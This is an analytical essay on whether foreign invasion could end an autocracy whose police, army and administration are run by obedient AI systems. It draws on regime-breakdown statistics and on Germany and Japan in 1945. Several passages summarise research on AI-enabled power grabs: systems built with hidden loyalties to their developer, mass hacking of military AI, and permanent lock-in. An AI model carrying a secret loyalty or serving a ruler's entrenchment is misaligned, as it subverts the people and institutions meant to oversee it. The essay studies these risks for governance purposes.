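# Foreign conquest and imposed regime change as a check on automated autocracies

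## Why outside force is treated separately from coups and uprisings

Autocracies, states in which one person or a small group rules without effective limits, have ended through coups, popular uprisings, successors who dismantled the systems they inherited, and foreign invasions. Invasion has drawn attention in the literature on artificial intelligence because most of the other routes depend on people inside the country who stop obeying. A ruler whose police, soldiers and officials were AI systems would rely on few people who could stop obeying.

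A regime is the group that governs a state and the rules it uses to choose its leaders. It can outlast any one leader, as in North Korea, which has had three rulers since 1948 but only one regime. Autocratic breakdown is the end of an autocratic regime, whether another autocracy or a democracy follows. Another autocracy replaced Iran's monarchy after it fell in 1979, while Portugal became a democracy within two years of its dictatorship's fall in 1974.

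In conquest, one state defeats another's armed forces and then controls its territory. In foreign-imposed regime change, one state removes another's ruler or ruling system, by invasion or other means. Germany went through both in 1945. But a conqueror may leave the local ruler in office, and a state may remove a foreign ruler without occupying the country.

In an internally automated regime, AI systems and machines that obey the ruler do most of the surveillance, policing, soldiering and administration. No such regime exists yet.

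### How regimes fall from within

A dictator cannot arrest, shoot or tax a whole population by himself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the premise that armed forces need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Power therefore spreads through society, even under a ruler who wants to keep all of it. Every way of ending a regime from within relies on defection, in which someone the ruler needs disobeys, deserts or changes sides.

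In a coup, people inside the state, usually officers, use part of the armed forces to take power. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Much then depends on what uncommitted commanders do in the first hours. If they expect the plot to succeed, they stay in their barracks, which helps it succeed. Expectations can also prevent coups. Mature democracies see few because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

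A mass uprising works through strikes, blockades and crowds too large to arrest. These deprive the ruler of money and order, but the turning point often comes when troops refuse his orders to clear the streets. A collective refusal of orders is a mutiny, so an uprising can turn into one. In Petrograd in 1917, regiments ordered to suppress the demonstrations joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days.

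Where the security forces stay loyal, privately owned weapons have mattered less than one might expect. Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), a literature review on why democracies arose and whether automation threatens them, found little correlation across countries between a heavily armed citizenry and democracy. Von Knebel cites Libya, where civilians owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007. The rebels of 2011 had army defectors on their side but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

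### What automation removes, and what it leaves

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how automation would affect each of these routes. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) would let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They claim that such an institution is feasible, but do not claim that it is likely.

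Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have wanted in a new situation. An AI system could store a far more detailed record of the founders' goals and answer new questions from it. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would protect the record from damage.

AI systems would also have to obey. Human officials may disobey because they have desires of their own, such as for survival or status. Designers could test AI systems in simulated crises, inspect their internal computations and reset them to an earlier state if their goals began to drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider obedience the less certain part of the case, because nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the intended goals reliably. They also point out that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI developers do today. It would need AI of only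 roughly human ability, and without competitors it could run slow and expensive checks.

They then list four past causes of government instability: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion. They divide rebellions by the role the regime's own supporters play. Often the army or the security forces launch the revolt or choose not to stop it. If faithful AI systems do the work of those forces, the regime has no essential human supporters left and this kind of revolt cannot happen. Rebels might also defeat supporters who resist to the end, but that becomes implausible once the regime is much stronger than its population.

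Surveillance would help keep the regime stronger, and its cost can be estimated from the paper's figures. In the extreme case, one AI system would watch each inhabitant around the clock. In 2022, renting eight high-end AI processors cost about $10 an hour, and the paper puts their combined speed at or above that of a human brain. At that rate, watching one person constantly for a year would cost roughly $88,000, more than the annual output per head of nearly every country. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and ten more years of that decline would reduce the cost to between $300 and $15,000. The paper also suggests that far less surveillance would probably be enough, since the regime would mainly have to stop people from acquiring the means to destroy it.

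The assumption of a wide power gap between a regime and its population may not hold. Von Knebel reports a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades, which might give a population back some of its power to threaten its rulers. But he says governments will probably have better weapons than their citizens and cheaper ways to detect revolt early. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the regime could keep such weapons out of the country.

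Foreign intervention is treated separately from coups and uprisings because automating the police and the civil service does nothing to prevent an invasion. A regime can watch, disarm and imprison the people inside its borders, but a foreign government can raise an army outside the regime's surveillance. The main examples of foreign intervention are invasions. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in defeat after twelve years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish conquistadors and their native allies attacked it.

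Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address foreign intervention with a separate assumption. Intervention would not matter if the world were highly unified, for instance under a world government, and they need only claim that such a government is feasible. Their claim about stability over millions of years applies to an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, so it does not cover a dictatorship with rivals of comparable strength. For institutions in general, they make the weaker claim that AI systems could serve the chosen goals faithfully "until an external source stops them".

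Automation would weaken the milder forms of foreign influence. In the economist Bryan Caplan's view, the visible wealth of free societies made Soviet party members lose faith in their own system. This requires officials who can lose faith. If AI systems with fixed goals ran the state, the sight of richer neighbours might make the population restless without changing the state apparatus. Force, unlike these milder forms, does not have to change anyone's mind inside the regime.

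80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, relies on this outside pressure in its article on totalitarian regimes that might last for millennia. It says that war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought totalitarian regimes down. In a rough calculation that it calls very uncertain, it gives a dictator a 5% chance of entrenching himself permanently if the technology allows it and he tries. The figure is this low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist.

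### Loyal machines and their makers

The lock-in argument starts from an institution that has already automated itself. Forethought's 2025 report describes how a ruler, or someone who wants to become one, might reach that point. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems put his orders first. Under pressure from a rival power, the state could deploy those systems before anyone had settled what they should do with an illegal order. He would then command AI troops with no reluctance to fire on a crowd. Strikes would lose much of their force because AI workers could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could discard even the allies who had helped him to power.

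The same report gives a reason to doubt that automation would close every internal route. Whoever builds the AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty to himself, which might pass from one generation of systems to the next until it reached the army. An attacker with a large lead in hacking could seize many military systems at once, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could protect itself. Nobody defects in such coups, because the machines keep obeying and only the person who commands them changes. Forethought counts foreign adversaries among those who might plant a secret loyalty, so another state could conceivably take control this way without sending an army. Invasion is therefore not the only vulnerability left, but it is the one that remains even if the ruler's control over his machines has no flaw.

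Existing states are a long way from this level of automation. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and that robots able to match humans at all physical tasks would take significant technical progress. AI has advanced quickly since, but a regime would also have to put it to use throughout its army, police and ministries. Von Knebel cites Gaza, where armed forces already use automated weaponry, and expects drones to reduce governments' need for soldiers. He thinks drones are unlikely to replace all human workers in defence in the near term, but the two works he cites for this date from 2010 and 2014, so they are weak evidence about the present.

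If a few battalions can carry out a coup, a few battalions of human soldiers could still overthrow a ruler who had automated the rest of his army, unless his machines were strong enough to suppress them. A ruler therefore needs much more automation to protect himself from his own army than to carry out a coup.

### Whose cooperation an invasion needs

An invasion can succeed without cooperation from anyone in the country under attack. No soldier or official there has to refuse an order, because the invader destroys or captures the forces that obey. Help from inside still makes invasion easier. The Spaniards in Mexico, for example, fought alongside peoples who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. Past invasions that succeeded with such help are a doubtful guide to how an army would fare against a regime whose subjects could do nothing to help.

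An automated dictator is no longer threatened by his own people's refusal to cooperate, but an invading government still needs its soldiers to fight and its taxpayers to pay. Von Knebel collects evidence of how much this need has constrained governments. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and some scholars explain these laws as concessions made to raise mass armies and war taxes. Democracies also appear to choose their wars more cautiously than autocracies, since opponents of a war can speak out and voters can punish a leader who loses one. The foreign public could therefore protect the dictator by refusing to support an invasion.

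An invader could automate as well. A government with robot soldiers would not have to ask its citizens to die, and von Knebel suggests that taxpayers might then be the remaining restraint on conquest. Automation on both sides would make invasion easier to start. It would also make other dictators possible invaders, and they may not want to free anybody.

### Four conditions

For outside force to end an automated autocracy, four things have to hold together:

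1. A capable outsider exists. Some state or alliance has the armed forces and the economy to defeat the regime. This fails if one government rules the world, or if the regime has pulled far enough ahead of its rivals in AI.
2. The outsider is willing. Its leaders judge the gain to be worth the cost, and enough of the people they depend on agree to fight and pay.
3. It can overcome the defence. That includes the regime's automated forces and any nuclear weapons, with which a losing ruler could make victory cost more than it is worth.
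4. It can replace the regime. An invader who defeats the army and then hands the same machinery of surveillance to a new strongman has ended one autocracy and begun another.

Outside force fails as a check if any one of the four conditions fails. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, and the four were independent, all of them would hold about 24% of the time. In practice they are linked. A strong defence or doubt about what would follow a victory makes outsiders less willing to attack, though a very capable outsider has less to fear from the same defence.

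## How often foreign armies have ended autocratic regimes

Foreign powers have ended few autocratic regimes since the Second World War. Of the 223 that fell between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, nine or ten, about 4%, fell to foreign force. The share since the French Revolution is probably above a tenth, because the great wars destroyed many governments at once. That longer record also includes democracies and colonies, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

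### Counting regimes and counting leaders

The figure for the years after 1945 is based on Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, which lists the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Tracked year by year, they add up to 4,587 country-years, or years of dictatorship summed across countries. The paper counts a regime as ended when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when a group that follows different rules replaces the rulers by force, or when the rulers themselves change the rules about who can lead. A dictator's death does not count if someone from his inner circle takes over under the same rules.

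The three researchers also recorded how each regime ended. The Quality of Government Institute republishes this variable, and its *Regime Failure* page lists nine kinds of ending, including "foreign imposition or invasion". Xavier Márquez's *all_gwf_periods*, a version of the data packaged for a book on authoritarianism, gives the number of regimes for the most common kinds. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018) gives the shares for all kinds, after merging some categories.

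| How the regime ended | Regimes | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 77 | 35% |
| Election | 59 | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 17% |
| Insurgency or civil war | 17 | 8% |
| Insiders changed the rules | 17 or 18 | 8% |
| Foreign imposition or invasion | 9 or 10 | 4% |
| State dissolved or lost control of the country | 4 or 5 | 2% |

The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the rounded percentages. The first four rows account for 191 of the 223 endings, leaving 32 for the last three, and only nine or ten foreign impositions fit both that remainder and the percentages.

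The regimes on the list that fell to invading armies include those of Cambodia and Uganda in 1979, Panama in 1989, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Several famous cases are missing. Germany, Italy and Japan had already lost the Second World War when the period begins. Grenada, which the United States invaded in 1983, has too few inhabitants to qualify. Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990 and declared it a province, but an American-led coalition restored the ruling family the next year, and the data show a single Kuwaiti regime from 1961 onwards. Other cases call for judgement, such as the North Vietnamese army's overthrow of the South Vietnamese regime in 1975, which a coder could reasonably call either an invasion or the end of a civil war.

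*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents a second dataset that goes back much further, the Historical Regime Data. It covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 polities from 1789 to 2016. The polities include sovereign states, former states such as Bavaria, and colonies such as British India. The coders dated the start and end of each regime to the day where they could, and chose the main reason for its end from 14 categories. Two of these, inter-state war and foreign intervention, involve outside force.

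Djuve and colleagues chart how common each category is over the whole period. The three largest are guided transformations by those in power (such as a monarchy turning itself into a republic), military coups and guided liberalization. Inter-state war is fourth, regimes still in place in 2016 are fifth, and foreign intervention is sixth, ahead of popular uprisings and civil wars. The size of the fifth category allows a rough estimate of the fourth and sixth. Each polity can have had only one surviving regime, so at most 197 of the 1,900 regimes survived, and foreign intervention accounts for no more than about 10%. If about 170 regimes survived, inter-state war accounts for at least 9% of all regimes and about 10% of those that ended. Inter-state war and foreign intervention together would then account for more than a tenth of endings, at least twice the share that Geddes and colleagues found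 for dictatorships after 1945.

Part of that difference comes from what the longer dataset includes. The German conquest of France in 1940 would add to the total, although it ended a democracy. The inter-state war category also covers defeat in general, so it can include a government that collapsed at home after losing a war abroad.

Djuve and colleagues also count smaller changes as new regimes, such as when a country that already holds competitive elections extends the vote from men to all adults. In the years and countries that both datasets cover, they find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy.

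Iran shows how the threshold for a new regime affects the count of regimes ended by invasion. British and Soviet troops invaded in 1941, and Reza Shah gave up the throne to his son. Geddes and colleagues treat the monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, because the shah and his chosen advisers governed throughout. They therefore treat the invasion as a change of ruler within that regime. Djuve and colleagues count the invasion as the end of one regime and the CIA-backed coup of 1953 as the end of another.

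The coup of 1953 is also hard to classify because both local and foreign actors were responsible for it. A dataset that allows one cause per ending has to leave one of them out. Djuve and colleagues therefore keep a second variable that records every process that mattered. They used it for Montenegro, which Allied and Serbian forces occupied at the end of the First World War. In November 1918 an assembly there voted to join the new Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes, though critics say the delegates did not represent the country. Djuve and colleagues code this as a transition directed from within in the main variable, and use the second to reflect the dispute over Serbia's role.

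*Catastrophic Success* (2021), by the political scientist Alexander Downes, lists 120 leaders whom foreign governments removed between 1816 and 2011, about six a decade. It covers elected leaders as well as dictators, and removals by covert operation as well as by invasion. A list of fallen autocracies would be shorter, since a foreign power can remove a leader and leave his regime in place. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies after the Second World War, whatever the cause, brought a change of regime.

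The nine or ten cases are the best starting point for estimating how often invasion ends a dictatorship, because they match the question in both the type of regime and how it ended. But they come from a period with no war between great powers on the scale of the two world wars.

### Waves of conquest

Regimes ended by war fall in clusters. Djuve and colleagues calculated the share of existing regimes that ended through inter-state war each year and smoothed the results. The curve is highest around the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and at the end of the Second World War, with smaller peaks after the First World War and in the 1860s and 1870s, when Italy and Germany absorbed their smaller states in a series of wars.

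In a general war, one campaign leads to the next. Napoleon's armies replaced governments from Spain to Poland, and the coalition that defeated him replaced many of them again. Hitler's conquests and the Allied victory did the same within six years. Some of the effects lasted long after the armies left. Djuve and colleagues count 16 regimes in Spain between the French occupation of 1808 and the constitutional monarchy of 1876.

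Between the world wars, Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936 and Germany annexed Austria in 1938. All four countries were autocracies, so neither case supports the idea that outside force is a way out of dictatorship.

From 1880 to 1914, between 1% and 5% of existing regimes broke down in any given year from all causes, compared with about 20% in the revolutionary year of 1848 and nearly as many in the years directly after each world war.

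No comparable wave of regimes has fallen to war since 1945. Between 1946 and 2010, about 70 dictatorships existed at a time on average, and a foreign power ended one every six or seven years. The causes of this decline matter for forecasts because some, such as nuclear weapons, might also protect an automated regime, while others, such as the practices of a particular international order, might not last.

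### If foreign force were the only way out

Suppose only a foreign attack could remove a ruler, because his soldiers cannot mutiny, his party cannot vote him out and no crowd can frighten his police. How long would his regime last if it faced foreign attack at the historical rate? Statisticians call this a competing-risks problem, because a regime can end in several ways and only the first to occur is observed.

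In this model, each route has a constant hazard rate, the chance per year that a regime still standing will end in that way. The routes are independent, so closing one leaves the others' rates unchanged, and the rates add up to a total hazard h. The chance that a regime survives t years is e^(−ht), its expected lifetime is 1/h, and its median lifetime, the age by which half of such regimes have ended, is 0.693/h.

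If the total hazard is h and a share s of all endings comes from outside, the foreign hazard is s × h. Closing all the other routes leaves only this hazard, so the expected lifetime rises from 1/h to 1/(s × h), a factor of 1/s. Regimes would last ten times as long on average if a tenth of endings came from outside, and 25 times as long if a twenty-fifth did.

Across all routes, autocratic regimes ended 223 times in 4,587 country-years, a hazard of 4.86% a year. If the hazard is constant, the median regime lasts 14 years. Geddes and colleagues report the same median for their regimes, so assuming a constant hazard does not distort the overall picture much. Counting ten of the endings as foreign gives a hazard of 0.22% a year, and counting nine gives 0.20%.

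| Routes still open | Chance of ending per year | Expected lifetime | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes | 4.86% | 21 years | 14 years | 0.8% |
| Foreign force only, 10 endings | 0.22% | 459 years | 318 years | 80% |
| Foreign force only, 9 endings | 0.20% | 510 years | 353 years | 82% |

On these assumptions, a regime that feared only foreign armies would have a median lifetime of more than three centuries. Foreign force would very rarely help anyone alive when the regime began, but it would still make permanence unlikely. At the rate based on ten endings, only about one regime in nine would last a thousand years, and almost none would last ten thousand. Lock-in over millions of years requires the risk of foreign overthrow to be almost exactly zero, which is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had to assume a dominant institution with no serious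 rivals.

Nine or ten events are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if invasions happened at random, ten of them would be compatible with true rates from about 0.10% to 0.40% a year, and so with median lifetimes from roughly 170 to 660 years. Invasions come in clusters, so the uncertainty is wider than that.

The Historical Regime Data, which cover a longer period, suggest that more than a tenth of regime endings came from war and intervention. If so, eliminating every other cause would extend a regime's life less than tenfold, a smaller gain than the shorter record implies.

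### Why three centuries is a misleading figure

Invaders choose their targets, and the rate of 0.22% is an average over regimes that ran very different risks, from the Soviet Union and China to small states with armies that barely functioned. Suppose, for illustration, that all ten foreign endings fell on the weakest quarter of the country-years. The rate there would be 0.87% a year, and the median lifetime about 80 years. The stronger regimes would have had no such ending in about 3,440 years of rule. That record is compatible with any rate up to about 0.09% a year, which means a median lifetime of about 800 years or more.

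A regime able to automate its army and police would probably be strong, since it would need advanced industry or a powerful ally to supply it, and both tend to discourage invaders. An average that includes Uganda under Idi Amin therefore probably overstates the danger such a regime would face from an ordinary invasion.

The assumption of independence also fails, because invaders have often relied on help from inside the country. In their analysis of what follows a breakdown, Geddes and colleagues set aside three collapses caused by foreign occupation, in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and distinguish them from cases in which foreign troops joined domestic opponents to oust a regime. If those three were the only cases in which invaders succeeded without local help, the foreign hazard would fall to 0.07% a year and the median regime lifetime would exceed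 a thousand years.

Even in that group, some invaders had local allies. In 2001, American forces in Afghanistan fought alongside the Northern Alliance, which had been at war with the Taliban for years. If automation deprived invaders of such allies, closing the internal routes to regime change would also partly close the external one, and the true gain in lifetime would be larger than 1/s.

On the other hand, some outsiders might be more willing to attack a dictatorship that would otherwise last for centuries. The median dictatorship lasts 14 years, so a government that dislikes a neighbouring one can usually wait for it to fall, which is easier than going to war. Whether outsiders would attack a longer-lived regime depends on how much they fear it or care about its subjects, and past rates of invasion don't measure that.

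A count of completed invasions also misses the effect of feared ones. In 1994 Haiti's military rulers agreed to leave largely because of the threat of invasion, when American paratroopers were already in the air. The count also omits any dictator who abandons a weapons programme or an attack on his neighbour because he fears invasion. He stays in power because he backed down, but his survival looks like evidence that outside force matters little. The data therefore understate how far foreign armies restrain dictators, though this restraint does not end their regimes.

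Foreign armies have also kept dictators in power. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. Márquez's file lists one Hungarian regime from 1947 to 1990 and one Czechoslovak regime from 1948 to 1989, so neither intervention appears as a break in rule. Both regimes fell once Moscow was no longer willing to use its army to protect them. An automated ruler would need such a protector less and would be less vulnerable if the protector withdrew.

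A dictator's own conduct affects the risk of invasion, and automation could change that conduct in either direction. Geddes and colleagues cite studies finding that rulers who expect punishment after losing power are more likely to start wars. Dictators with wide personal power have good reason to expect it, since 69% of them were exiled, imprisoned or dead after losing office. Geddes and colleagues also suggest that a ruler threatened by protests or insurgents might attack a neighbour to rally support. A ruler secure against both would have less reason to attack, and so would provoke fewer invasions.

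In *How Dictatorships Work*, however, the same researchers blame much of the world's erratic and warlike behaviour on dictators who monopolize decisions. If machines replaced his officers and party colleagues, nobody at home could stop such a dictator from starting a war he might lose. Wars of that kind have ended regimes. Amin's attack on Tanzania, for example, brought the Tanzanian army to Uganda's capital. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. The second seems more likely to matter for an ambitious ruler with a strong army, whom other states would also have most reason to fear.

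Finally, using a constant hazard assumes that the future will resemble 1946–2010, which was unusually free of great-power war. If one general war came each century and gave every regime a one-in-five chance of destruction, these wars would add about 0.22% a year to the hazard, as much as all the invasions since 1945, and cut the median lifetime from 318 years to about 160. If states compete over advanced AI, such wars might become more frequent, or better weapons might make conquest too dangerous to attempt. The historical average gives no evidence about which would happen.

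## Germany and Japan in 1945

Invaders have often had help from inside the country they attacked. Germany in 1945 came closest to being conquered without it. Few German units changed sides, no large uprising opened the way for the Allies, and the government kept fighting until foreign troops held most of the country. Japan surrendered three months later on its emperor's order, with most of its army undefeated. An automated army could follow either pattern, fighting past the point where human soldiers would give up or stopping everywhere at once on a single command.

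### Germany after the July plot

In the summer of 1944 Germany was losing on both fronts. It lost roughly 400,000 men within weeks to a Soviet offensive in Belarus, and American, British and Canadian armies had landed in France. On 20 July Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in the room where Hitler was meeting his staff. He and the other conspirators meant to seize the state and negotiate an end to the war, but Hitler survived and the coup collapsed the same night.

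Most senior German commanders refused to join the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. According to Richard Evans's *Into Dust*, a review of Ian Kershaw's history *The End* (2011), some expected the plot to fail, some thought it treachery at a dangerous moment for the country, and some felt bound by their personal oath to Hitler. Afterwards Hitler and Himmler purged the armed forces and kept only officers who obeyed without question.

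In an interview with Laurence Rees, *Why the Nazis didn't surrender*, Kershaw explained why nobody managed a second attempt. In Italy, the Fascist Grand Council had turned against Mussolini in 1943, and the king was another focus of loyalty. Germany had no king, Hitler had refused to create a party senate, and the cabinet had not met for years. Only Hitler could have negotiated peace, and he always refused. When Himmler approached the Western Allies in April 1945, Hitler stripped him of his offices. Kershaw believes that if the bomb had killed Hitler, the war would probably have ended months earlier and millions would have lived.

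He also thinks a revolution from below was impossible. In 1918 a naval mutiny set off a revolution, and the officer corps abandoned the monarchy. But by 1944 the police and the party punished the slightest sign of defeatism, and the war had scattered the people who might have organised a revolt.

### Why soldiers and officials carried on

Loyalty to Hitler does little to explain why German soldiers kept fighting in the last weeks. Interrogators of soldiers captured in the west found that 62% professed loyalty to him in January 1945 and only 21% by the end of March. Evans, following Kershaw, gives more weight to terror as an explanation. Military courts condemned at least 30,000 German soldiers to death during the war, and firing squads shot about 20,000 of them. In the First World War the courts had passed 150 death sentences and the army had carried out 48. By one estimate, about a quarter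 of a million men still deserted before the chaos of the final months.

Civilians faced similar threats. In April Himmler ordered his men to shoot every male in any house that showed a white flag. The Nazi Party also took charge of the Volkssturm, a militia of poorly armed civilian conscripts, about 175,000 of whom died.

Germans kept fighting out of fear of the enemy as well as fear of the regime, though fear of the enemy was much stronger in the east. *The End*, a Times Higher Education review of Kershaw's book, describes how some soldiers and civilians in the west welcomed the invaders, while troops in the east fought hard to keep the Red Army out. Many Germans knew what their own forces had done in the Soviet Union and expected revenge. Leading Nazis also had reason to hold out because they expected to stand trial for their crimes.

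Officials needed less pressure to keep working. Judges kept sentencing people, and administrators kept issuing orders that nobody could carry out. In February 1945 the finance minister proposed higher taxes on water, gas and electricity, and argued that this would do little harm because much of the population no longer had a regular supply. When a senior official in Hitler's chancellery was asked after the war why he had kept working, he did not understand the question. He thought loyalty to the state was his duty.

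Historians disagree about the effect of the Allied demand for unconditional surrender, which Roosevelt announced at Casablanca in January 1943. The Allies wanted to avoid a repeat of 1918, when an armistice let German nationalists blame the defeat on traitors at home. Surviving German generals later said that the demand had tied them to Hitler by leaving them no other future. Maclean's account of Kershaw's argument also says that the demand kept the army fighting, because soldiers dreaded a Soviet invasion. But Evans reports that historians have dismissed the generals' claim as an excuse, and that one senior general admitted the high command had hardly noticed the demand. According to StrategyPage's *The End*, Kershaw argues that the Germans would not have accepted any terms the Allies could have offered until the catastrophe was complete. The generals' testimony is weak because they had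 an obvious interest in blaming Allied policy. Fear of the Soviets is better attested, and softer wording from the Allies would not have removed it.

### The destruction of the army and the transfer of authority

In the autumn of 1944 Himmler and Goebbels found enough men to rebuild the army one last time, and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, found the weapons. The Allies then destroyed this rebuilt army. The National's *Those most loyal to Hitler doomed Germany* puts German military deaths in the war at 5.5 million, nearly 2.5 million of them in the last ten months. In April 1945 American forces surrounded the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and took more than 300,000 prisoners. On 16 April about 2.5 million Soviet and Polish troops attacked towards Berlin, against fewer than a million defenders. By the time the city's garrison surrendered on 2 May, about 80,000 of the attackers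 were dead or missing.

Hitler killed himself on 30 April and left Admiral Karl Dönitz as head of state. On 7 May General Alfred Jodl signed an unconditional surrender on Dönitz's behalf, and German commanders signed again in Berlin the next day. Goebbels had tried to prepare a resistance movement, the Werwolf, but Evans finds that it achieved almost nothing. Once Hitler was dead, few people wanted to keep fighting for his regime.

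The Allies let Dönitz's government exist for about two weeks, then arrested its members. On 5 June, the four Allied commanders signed the *Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany and the Assumption of Supreme Authority* in Berlin. In it, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and France stated that Germany had no central government able to accept responsibility for the country, and they therefore took supreme authority themselves. They divided Germany into four occupation zones and, according to U.S. State Department records, had agreed to set up a joint Control Council for matters affecting the whole country.

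### How machines would have changed Germany's defeat

Stauffenberg's July 1944 coup attempt against Hitler depended on other officers defecting, and too few did. In an automated army, he would have had no officers to recruit. But planting the bomb took only one man with access to Hitler, and automating the army would not have removed everyone who came near him.

Soldiers' choices mattered more in the last months. Machines would not have deserted, so Hitler would not have had to shoot 20,000 of his own men. They would also have fought as hard on the Rhine as on the Oder, which would probably have made the western advance slower and bloodier. But much of the German army came close to fighting as machines would, and it still lost because the Allies had far more men, factories and fuel. German tanks and aircraft stood idle for lack of petrol in 1945, and robots would also have stopped without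 power or spare parts.

Near the end of the war, some Germans did refuse to carry out destruction that obedient machines would have carried out. On 19 March Hitler told his commanders to destroy everything that might fall into enemy hands, including the industry and transport that German civilians would need after the war. Speer and many officers and local officials left most of it standing. The party chief of Franconia threatened to burn villages that raised white flags, but nobody seems to have done it.

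Germany's surrender depended on Hitler's death and on his subordinates' willingness to obey Dönitz. A successor could stop an automated army if it followed his orders. But if it followed only the dead ruler's orders, and his last order was to fight on, the invaders would have to destroy it machine by machine.

### Japan under blockade

Most of Japan's navy and merchant fleet had been sunk by the summer of 1945, but the Japanese government had not surrendered. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes that defeat differs from surrender because surrender is a political decision.

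American commanders disagreed about how to force that decision. According to Richard Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* (2015), the navy thought invading Japan would be folly, while the army feared the American public would tire of a long siege. In May 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff combined siege and invasion. The navy and the air force would blockade and bomb Japan until November, when troops would land on Kyushu, the southernmost main island.

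The blockade also restricted food, and Japan had long relied on imports and moved much of its domestic harvest by sea. Average consumption fell from about 2,000 calories a day in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945. On 11 August a new bombing directive gave priority to the railways. They were the last means of moving food in bulk to the areas that could not feed themselves, where roughly half the population lived. Frank estimates that if the war had continued, a few days or weeks of such attacks would have put millions at risk of starvation.

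Japan's leaders expected the invasion, and their strategy, called Ketsu Go, was to kill so many Americans on the beaches that Washington would negotiate. They guessed correctly that the landing would come on Kyushu and placed fourteen divisions there, while American planners had expected eight to ten. Japan also had about 10,700 aircraft, many intended for suicide attacks. The original American estimate was 2,500 to 3,000. When intercepted messages revealed the build-up in July, some American planners began to doubt that the landing should go ahead.

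Until August the Japanese government also hoped that the Soviet Union, with which it was not at war, would mediate a peace, but Japanese leaders never agreed on terms to offer. In July the ambassador in Moscow advised Tokyo to accept unconditional surrender provided the imperial house was preserved, and Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori rejected the advice.

### The emperor's decision

An American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The army would not accept that the bomb was atomic until it had investigated, and the navy's chief of staff argued that the United States could not have many. Early on 9 August Tokyo learned that the Soviet Union had declared war and invaded Manchuria, the region of northern China that Japan had controlled since the 1930s.

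That morning an inner cabinet of six men, which could act only unanimously, discussed surrender terms. During the meeting they heard that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki. *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat*, in The Moscow Times, gives death tolls of 140,000 for Hiroshima and 80,000 for Nagasaki. Togo wanted to accept the terms the Allies had issued at Potsdam in July on one condition, that the monarchy survive. Army Minister Anami Korechika and the two chiefs of staff wanted three more conditions: that Japan disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid occupation.

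In Frank's account, the decisive shift came that afternoon. Former prime minister Konoe Fumimaro, the emperor's brother Prince Takamatsu and a former foreign minister persuaded the emperor's closest adviser, Kido Koichi, that the Allies would treat four conditions as a refusal. Emperor Hirohito came to agree. Late that night the prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, asked Hirohito to break the deadlock, and Hirohito backed Togo. The Americans replied that the emperor would be subject to the occupation commander. Anami and others found this unacceptable, but on 14 August Hirohito intervened again to enforce acceptance. Japanese radio broadcast his recorded announcement the next day.

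### Atomic bombs or the Soviet attack

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that the Soviet attack influenced Japan's decision to surrender more than the bombs did. His main evidence is what Japan's government did between 6 and 9 August. On 7 August, after the cabinet had discussed Hiroshima, Togo cabled Moscow, urgently asking for an answer on mediation. According to Suzuki's biography, he made his final decision to end the war when he heard of the Soviet invasion. Hasegawa also doubts that the number of dead moved the leadership much, since it was prepared to sacrifice millions more to preserve the *kokutai*, the national order headed by the emperor. He thinks Soviet entry alone might have brought surrender before November, but the bombs alone would not have.

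Frank relies on what Hirohito said at the time. The emperor spoke repeatedly of his lost confidence in Ketsu Go, of the destruction from conventional and atomic bombing, and of the "domestic situation", a euphemism for fear that hungry and exhausted subjects would revolt. He explicitly mentioned the Soviet attack only twice. When the army's vice chief of staff heard of the attack, he drew up a plan to continue the war under military rule, and Anami approved it. Frank takes this as a sign of how Tokyo would have reacted to a Soviet attack if no atomic bombs had been dropped.

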